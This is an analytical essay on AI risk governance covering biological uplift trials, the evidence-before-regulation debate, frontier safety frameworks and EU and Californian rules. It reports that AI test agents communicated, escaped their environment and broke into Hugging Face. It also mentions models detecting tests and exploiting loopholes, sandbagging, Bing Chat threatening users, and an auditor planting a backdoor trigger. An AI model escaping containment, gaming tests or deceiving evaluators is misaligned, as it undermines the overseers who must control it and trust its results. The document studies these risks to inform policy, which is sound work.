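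Automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought might have worked without anybody describing the attack in advance. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so an earlier version might have done worse. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

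There is therefore a strong case that the attack was foreseeable in enough detail to decide on safeguards. By June, OpenAI had evidence that its agents were communicating and leaving their test environment, which was reason enough to monitor the tests or stop them. OpenAI's reading is more convincing about the details, including the number of agents, the choice of target and the mistaken belief about the scorer. In June, an assessor would have had no basis for estimating the probability of that exact sequence of events.

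The risk persisted after OpenAI described it publicly. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 attacks succeeded. In one episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

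## Biological risk and the argument over waiting for evidence

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could work backwards from harm that had already happened. With biological weapons, that kind of evidence might come only after a great many deaths, so researchers have tried to measure beforehand whether a language model makes people better at developing such weapons than other resources would. They call the difference uplift.

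NIST included biological weapons in its 2024 profile even though the studies it cited had found that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". NIST limited this conclusion to the best models at the time of the studies. It added that anyone making a biological or chemical weapon would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure, so a model's effect would depend on whether a lack of information was holding attackers back.

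### Two studies of models from 2023

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. Some people in each group could use only the internet, while the others could also use GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, and specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

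People with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, scoring an average of 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one, which sometimes refused.

Neither difference was statistically significant once OpenAI had corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who run many tests will find some apparent effects by chance, so they require stronger evidence for each one. With 50 comparisons, for example, a result counts only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 20. OpenAI notes that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also doubts that the usual statistics suit this purpose, because they are designed to prevent false alarms, and overlooking a dangerous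 model may do far more harm than investigating a safe one.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes an experiment in which teams of three researchers played attackers. Each of the 12 main teams had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Experts then rated the plans on a nine-point scale.

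The plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had too few teams to settle much, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues write that they did not measure how far the models were from being dangerous.

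One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it often went back to Google. The result therefore partly reflects the developer's safeguards. *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a 2024 forum discussion, includes the objection that NIST's draft cited the RAND study without mentioning that it covered only models offered through an API. An API leaves the developer in control, but people who download a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

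Other readers took the two studies to show more than they did. A forum post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* discussed an experiment in which most scores had gone up. Walsh (2024), in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the limitations of such work, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". NIST chose its words more carefully but still relied on studies of planning and information. In June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) referred to the draft category as "CBRN Information". NIST added "or Capabilities" to the name in July, although neither study had tested whether a model helps anyone in a laboratory.

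### A rating in July 2025 and a trial that was still running

A year later, developers found their own tests less reassuring. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was applying extra safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out such help.

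While OpenAI was making that decision, 153 novices were taking part in a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, believe it is the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The few earlier hands-on studies had either involved no more than ten people or lasted only a short time.

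Most participants were undergraduates, and half of them studied biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

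The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five without one (6.6%). This gives no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few to conclude much from. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without a model and 40% with one. At the success rates they saw, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and that they would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

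They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimates that people with a language model are 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 of 1,000 novices could do the task with the internet alone, the best estimate for those with a model is 142, but any number from 74 to 262 would be reasonably consistent with the data. Language models could therefore reduce the number of people who succeed or more than double it. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

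Other results point to modest help. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without one, and those with a model succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the group with models completed the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

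None of this establishes the probability of an attack. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database in which 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years, about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. A very small number of attempts multiplied by 1.42 is still very small, although a single success could be catastrophic. Hong and colleagues also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

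### How quickly the results aged

Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 was available only for the last 12 sessions. They published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about five times as long as GPT-5's. A time horizon can't be converted into a measure of skill at biology, but the difference suggests that the trial's models were well behind the best available by publication. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer systems and better tools may help novices more.

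NIST had the same difficulty in July 2024, because the OpenAI and RAND studies had tested models from about a year before. In 2025 RAND published a quite different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show that a model gives useful answers to someone who knows what to ask, but they can't show how much better people do with the model than without it, which is what the trial tried to measure.

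Anthropic's 2026 ratings distinguish between two levels of danger, CB-1 and CB-2. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how it tested the models, the company treated the CB-1 threshold as reached but judged that CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, was not. It wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

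### Who has to prove what

The trial supports opposite decisions, depending on where the burden of proof lies. Its main result showed no uplift, so a developer that adds safeguards only after a study demonstrates uplift would have no reason to add any. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling, so a developer that drops safeguards only after a study rules out serious uplift would keep them. OpenAI reasoned in the second way in July 2025. NIST's evidence limit is closer to the first, although NIST asked only for a body of evidence, not proof of harm.

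The choice between these rules depends partly on costs. In the simplest case, a safeguard that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth having if the probability p of that loss satisfies:

p > C / L

If the safeguard costs $10 million and the loss would be $50 billion, the safeguard is worth its cost as long as p exceeds one in 5,000. A trial with 153 people could not show that p is lower than that, so requiring a statistically significant result before acting would be a poor rule in this case.

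The formula's obvious weakness is that it will justify almost anything if L is large enough. Someone who imagines a loss of $50 trillion needs a probability of only one in five million to defend the same safeguard, and nobody can check a number like that. Much of the case for waiting for evidence comes from this problem.

### The case for an evidence limit

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect statements from people who want a high standard of evidence for AI regulation. They disagree with many of these statements, but warn against treating the people who made them as a single camp or judging them by short quotations.

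The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them against, and they advise policymakers not to act on them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the risks of the most powerful models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject it, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

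Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

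An evidence limit also has practical advantages, such as letting other people check a document's claims. Before the trial, specialists and expert forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without a model and 27% with one. A regulator who relied on these predictions would have assumed that models more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues found that both predictions were too high and that the expected difference did not appear.

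Waiting for evidence also directs effort towards harms that are happening now. A school with one member of staff responsible for AI safety will probably do more good by dealing with fake intimate images of pupils than by planning for an engineered pandemic. Written guidance to test for a danger is of little use if nobody knows what a positive result would look like. Speculation can also serve commercial interests. An established developer could use a frightening scenario that no experiment would disprove to argue for licences that its smaller competitors can't afford.

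A high standard of evidence does not always protect work on present harms, though. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, argued that there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI systems. NIST had found the evidence for the same harm strong enough to include it. People who agree that policy needs evidence may still disagree about how much is enough, and opponents of a rule can always ask for more.

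### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they object that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture and that a strict standard can prevent people from improving it.

Some dangers produce little warning before the first disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those nine successes did not show that the risk was low, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in 20. For the same reason, a long period without a successful biological attack is little guide to what will happen when a new tool changes who is able to attempt one.

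A lack of evidence may also mean nobody has looked. Researchers can easily count offensive statements by a language model, and developers can train the model to avoid them. Subtler prejudice in how it describes different groups is harder to measure and may remain after that training. Casper and colleagues add that AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds and that many have worked for or taken money from the companies they study.

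Collecting evidence about biological risk can itself be dangerous, a problem that their paper does not discuss. OpenAI kept its 2024 experiment small because each repetition would expose more people to information about biological threats. The small sample made it hard to detect anything but a very large effect. An evidence threshold may therefore be hardest to meet for the risks that researchers most need to handle carefully.

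Developers hold much of the other evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. The company fixed the faults but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report that others could have learned from. They also cite common legal advice that companies avoid writing down dangers in documents that could later help an opponent in court. Outsiders studying biological risk face a similar barrier. Only OpenAI could have given its expert participants a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

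Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence on AI with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which exaggerated scientific doubt to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's article had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was denying it. That history warns against refusing to accept evidence, but it is less useful where evidence is really missing.

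Their example of the ozone layer fits AI better. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to look for it. If the scientists had considered only damage that had already been measured, the search might have started much later.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a particular use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, let outsiders test the models and report serious incidents. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

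Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their 15 proposals of this kind. The first is that the rules would be too burdensome. They reply that most are much lighter than substantive rules, and that leading developers had already promised to do some of what they require. This reply is convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic, but less so for a small company that has made no such promises and has no staff for the paperwork. A threshold based on computing power or cost could exempt such a company. Casper and colleagues accept that these thresholds are poor measures of danger, but think the harm from occasionally requiring unnecessary paperwork is negligible.

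The other objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that evidence-based policy is working as intended if the new information persuades policymakers to act. This answers people who want decisions to follow the evidence, but it may not reassure a company that expects officials to misread its reports or competitors to exploit them.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, red-teaming and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that they did not say what regulators should do about any of these. Both groups would want strong evidence before a highly restrictive rule. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both a later article on the subject by Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 others (*Science*, 2025) and the paper by Casper and colleagues.

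### Another way to choose which risks to cover

Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper were all in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues chose its subjects very differently from NIST. They cover what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, even where the evidence is thin. In 2026 they narrowed the report to these risks and dropped several well-documented problems from the 2025 edition, on the grounds that other bodies, such as a UN scientific panel, would deal with them.

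| Risk | NIST profile (2024) | International AI Safety Report (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Covered | Largely left to other assessments |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control over AI systems | No category | Covered |
| Effects on jobs | Mentioned, but no category | Covered |

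Bengio and colleagues do not use evidence to decide which risks to include, so they have to tell readers how much evidence there is for each one. For example, they write that harm from scams and blackmail is well documented but that systematic data on how common or severe it is remain limited. Readers then need not assume that every risk in the report is well established. This approach requires more careful reading than NIST's, and a hurried reader may notice only that a risk is listed.

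Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests one way out of the dilemma: governments could decide in advance that stricter controls will take effect if a certain capability or pattern of misuse appears. This would let them prepare before the evidence arrives without yet imposing those controls. But the trigger is difficult to set for biological risk. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Two years later, Hong and colleagues found that there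 was still no agreement on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

Even a clear trigger depends on tests that predict what happens in real use. Tests don't do this reliably, a problem called the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a system without noticing a dangerous capability.

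Hong and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. The best models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, yet they gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The models often suggested wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes or ask better questions. Assessors therefore can't adjust for the gap by assuming that test scores are always too high or always too low.

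### Which arguments the biological case supports

People who want evidence first can fairly cite the laboratory trial. Without it, the best available figures would have been badly wrong forecasts and benchmark scores that overstated how much novices would gain. The trial also shows that researchers can measure what Casado calls marginal risk, at least roughly, even on a subject this sensitive. Its results would be a weak basis for severely restricting the models it tested.

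But the trial happened because people took the risk seriously before there was much evidence for it. Its two funders were Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. OpenAI ran its 2024 experiment under a policy on severe risks. If funders had required more evidence of the risk before paying for research, there might have been no experiments to cite.

The case also supports the argument about gaps in the research. In July 2024, NIST fairly summarized the research on planning and information, but there was hardly any research on laboratory work, and the first large trial was still a year away. A reader could easily have taken NIST's phrase "minimal assistance" as a finding about the overall danger.

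The studies became outdated quickly, which is a more serious problem than their small size when a document is limited to existing evidence. NIST's profile still relies on studies of models from 2023, although developers have since released systems that they treat as able to help novices. A document that relies on existing evidence should at least name the models tested and set a date for rechecking the conclusion.

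The amount of evidence required to include a risk should also depend on the consequences of including it. Bommasani and colleagues make a good case for caution about policies that would be costly or hard to reverse. But the NIST profile is voluntary, and another entry, marked as thinly supported, would have added a page or two. The limit is therefore harder to justify when deciding which risks to mention than it would be when deciding what to ban.

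## Company frameworks and laws that ask for unlisted risks

Once somebody has described a risk, adding it to a voluntary guide is easy. If nobody has, a rule can instead require a company to search for new risks before releasing a model, watch for them afterwards, or plan its response to a surprise, as NIST suggests under MANAGE 2.3. Developers of the largest models have mostly written their own rules on severe risks, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. EU and Californian rules now rely partly on those policies.

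### How a framework gets from a danger to a safeguard

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research, including work on the system itself. The company is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

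For biological weapons, OpenAI's staff first write a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to an attack. They then set two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering with laboratory equipment and no human help.

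Staff then run automated tests before a release and compare the results with warning levels they set in advance. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development. The committee only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to follow them.

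All of this depends on the threat model. If nobody has described a danger, OpenAI has no threshold to set and no test to run. The company also tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, each shown here with an invented example of a risk that would fail it:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A risk that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm | Any harm that nobody has described |
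| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | A danger that nobody knows how to test for |
| Severe | The harm could reach the level defined above | A chatbot fraud that costs one retailer $10 million |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Scam emails no better or cheaper than people already wrote |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible remedy | A slow decline in pupils' writing that schools could reverse |

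These criteria exclude unknown risks, but not speculative ones. OpenAI does not require evidence of past harm, so a danger that has never caused harm can qualify if somebody can explain how it would come about and how to measure it. OpenAI also notes that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. NIST's evidence limit would exclude some of these dangers.

OpenAI lists five more capabilities as "Research Categories", which do not yet meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Another is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. In the same version, OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet the criteria, and said it would handle that risk through other policies. All of these are risks that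 OpenAI has already described.

### Twelve frameworks and their scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised, at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish one. It scores each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a sentence about what a company "may consider". Researchers other than the original scorer then checked the scores for consistency.

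One criterion covers the search for unknown risks before release. To score well, a company has to commit to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for anything that could go wrong instead of checking for listed dangers. The company's own search counts for 70% of the score and a search by outsiders for 30%. Another criterion covers monitoring for new risks after release.

| Company | Coverage of known risks | Search for unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release |
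| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 25% |

Nine companies scored zero on searching for unlisted risks before release. Amazon and G42 earned a few points for indicating that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA earned a few for saying that it may test for "emerging risks".

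Meta did much better on monitoring after release. It describes workshops and regular exercises on new threats, allows for "entirely new risk domains", and promises to design tests for the threats it finds. But it doesn't say how often the exercises happen. According to Stelling and colleagues, the process also starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a model that can carry out most but not all of one.

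A company can do well in the overall ranking without looking for unknown risks. Searching for them before release counts for 5% of the total score, a fifth of one of four equally weighted parts. Anthropic came first with 34%, and a perfect score for this search would have raised its total to 39%.

A company that scored 0% has not promised a search, but it may still conduct one. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks. A company may also break a promise that earned it points. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a report on its testing.

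The researchers disclose that they work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal that three of them helped write, so a company with a different idea of good risk management might object to the overall ranking. The zeros are harder to dispute, because a company would have to point to a commitment that the researchers had overlooked.

In the 2023 beta version of its framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk". In the 2025 version, OpenAI says it reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns something significant. These reviews would let it add newly discovered dangers, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to look for new ones.

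Cohere excludes nuclear weapons and autonomous AI for an unusual reason. It considers studies of how likely such capabilities are to arise and cause harm too immature. NIST's evidence limit is similar, but Cohere names the risks it leaves out. Most of the twelve companies give little or no explanation for their exclusions.

### Changes since the assessment

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks before Stelling and colleagues had finished their work. Google DeepMind had said that its monitoring after release would draw on sources including misuse incidents, further testing and updated threat models, but it now refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company may be monitoring as carefully as before, but outsiders have fewer details to check.

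Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 0% for unknown risks based on the May 2025 version of its framework. They did not score the third version, which Anthropic published in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed. In that version, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, a decision it explained publicly at length.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its next model might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity. The company was still using its old scale in November, when it gave a "Critical" cybersecurity rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).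 The rewrite could still include other changes, such as a return of the 2023 workstream.

Some companies now publish separate documents about the new legal requirements. Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues did not score it because they considered Anthropic's main policy more comprehensive. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, describes a similar document from OpenAI about California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A company's best-known framework may therefore no longer contain all its commitments.

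### The EU's list and California's definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from what those models can do. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements.

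The Code's authors specified four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also look for others, in three steps:

1. It lists the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on general research, on what it knows about its own and similar models, and on reports of incidents.
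2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The possible sources go beyond the model's capabilities to include its tendencies, the tools and access people give it, and the setting in which they use it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic, and assesses them together with the four specified ones.

Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot is making teenagers worse at writing essays. The harm is not on the EU's list of four risks, but the developer would have to consider it as a possible risk to society. The developer might reasonably conclude that the effect is too small to be systemic. The harm would probably not qualify under OpenAI's five criteria, because it develops slowly and schools could reverse it.

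The developer still has to think of a risk before listing it. The duty is most useful when someone else, such as a teacher who has noticed weaker essays, already knows about the risk, because the developer has to collect information it might otherwise ignore. It cannot reveal a harm that has left no sign anywhere.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Large developers must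 publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks.

A risk can count as "foreseeable" under the law even if the developer did not foresee it, because courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated. A company that never considered hidden instructions in emails could hardly call them unforeseeable if security researchers had been publishing examples for years. An event that nobody could have anticipated would fall outside the definition.

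The EU's AI Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects when it defines systemic risk, so the contrast with California is only partial. The more important difference is that a signatory to the EU's Code must look beyond the specified risks, while a developer in California can comply by managing the kinds of incident that legislators have already described.

People will disagree about what was foreseeable. California's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable, while OpenAI called it a rare combination of events. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A court would therefore have few established professional standards for judging what a careful developer should have expected.

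### Why there is no proven method to require

Other industries have ways of finding hazards that have never caused an accident. In a hazard and operability study, engineers combine words such as "no", "more" and "less" with the measurements of a process. For a pipe in a chemical plant, they might combine "more" with "pressure" and ask what would happen if the pressure rose too high, even if it never has. For the test in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, combining "more" with "communication" would have led to the useful question of what would happen if the agents communicated.

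The method works well for a pipe because engineers know what the pipe is for and can list its pressures, temperatures and flows. A general-purpose model has no definite purpose, and its parts and users interact in ways that are hard to trace. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such techniques come from simpler, more predictable systems and are harder to apply to general-purpose AI.

Another technique is to begin with a harm and work backwards through its possible causes. An assessor could start with "a hospital's records become unusable" and find a cause that nobody had considered. This could reveal unknown causes of a known harm, but not unknown harms. Ziosi and colleagues also cite a warning that the technique deals poorly with forces that reinforce each other, such as competition between developers.

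Records of past incidents help even less with new kinds of events, and public databases still favour incidents that attracted attention. Lists of risks from the research literature give assessors a common starting point, but can also seem complete when they are not. Many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products, when the model's developer has already finished most of its tests.

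Ziosi and colleagues therefore treat two questions as open: how to identify unknown risks that arise from complex interactions, and how to identify events without precedent. They classify both as challenges to traditional risk management, not as failures by companies to apply an agreed solution. A regulator can order a chemical plant to carry out a study that has worked in thousands of other plants, but it has no equally proven method to prescribe to an AI developer.

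### Ways of looking, and what they have found

Developers can still look for unlisted risks through open-ended red-teaming, staged release, incident reporting and monitoring after release. There is little public evidence that any of these has revealed a severe risk that nobody had already described.

Red-teaming has the advantage of coming before release. Testers without a fixed list can follow up odd behaviour that an automated test would record as a wrong answer or not record. But they have limited time and can only try what occurs to them. A group with varied backgrounds will probably try more things, for the reasons Boyarskaya and colleagues gave for consulting people a system might affect.

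Incident reporting lets other companies learn from an incident that surprised one company. The best example is the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face detected and made public before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. OpenAI called it "a new kind of security incident". However, the attack is weak evidence of an unlisted risk, because OpenAI's framework already covered both hacking and long-range autonomy. The report showed how a known danger could arise, but only after the harm had begun.

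Monitoring after release draws on far more people than any test. Players of AI Dungeon found that they could use a fantasy game to discuss almost anything, and users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it could produce threats against them. These cases show that the public can quickly find behaviour a developer has not prevented, though the developers may have anticipated it.

Staged release limits the number of people who can come to harm while a developer watches. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and said that it would expand access over the following weeks. How much a developer can learn this way depends on the size of the group. If a model causes some harm once in every n conversations, the chance that a trial of m conversations includes at least one case is:

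P = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including a case, and a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Even then, somebody has to recognise the case as a problem. These figures hold only if the trial group behaves like later users. Security professionals testing their clients' networks will not show how a lonely teenager might use the same model. Some harms also appear only when millions of people use a system at once.

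### Whether anyone can audit the search

A regulator cannot check the risks a company has found against a complete list, because there isn't one. If the company reports that it found nothing new, it may have searched carefully or hardly at all. The regulator could punish the company for missing something that nobody could have found, or let it pass with an empty report.

Auditors can struggle to judge compliance even when a framework names the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as High for cybersecurity, without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

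Both sides could cite the same table in the framework, where OpenAI mentions autonomy in the description of the risk but not in the safeguards for large-scale internal use listed beside it. OpenAI also classes long-range autonomy as a Research Category, a group that includes capabilities it cannot yet measure rigorously. An auditor would have had to decide what the table meant and then find a way to test for long-range autonomy.

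A duty to search can be more specific than this. Stelling and colleagues' criteria give an auditor several questions to ask:

- Did the search take place before release?
- How much time, money and access to the model did the testers have, and why was that enough?
- What expertise did they need, and did they have it?
- Did outsiders carry out a search as well?
- When testers found something new, did the company revise its account of how harm could occur?

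A company can answer all of these requests with documents, whether or not it found any unlisted risks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies keep a similar record of their assumptions, their methods for identifying risks, and every later change. A regulator could then penalise a company that didn't search without penalising one that searched and found nothing.

Companies already accept audits of this kind in principle. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic planned outside reviews about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were good. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. But none of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

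Checking the process has a serious weakness, because a company could hold a two-hour workshop every year, keep full records and still learn nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a good process from a poor one. An auditor could partly solve this by planting a fault. For example, the auditor might secretly train a model to reveal customers' addresses whenever a prompt contains a certain word, then see whether the testers notice. Repeated failure to notice would be good evidence that the search is inadequate, though success would show only that the testers can find the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant.

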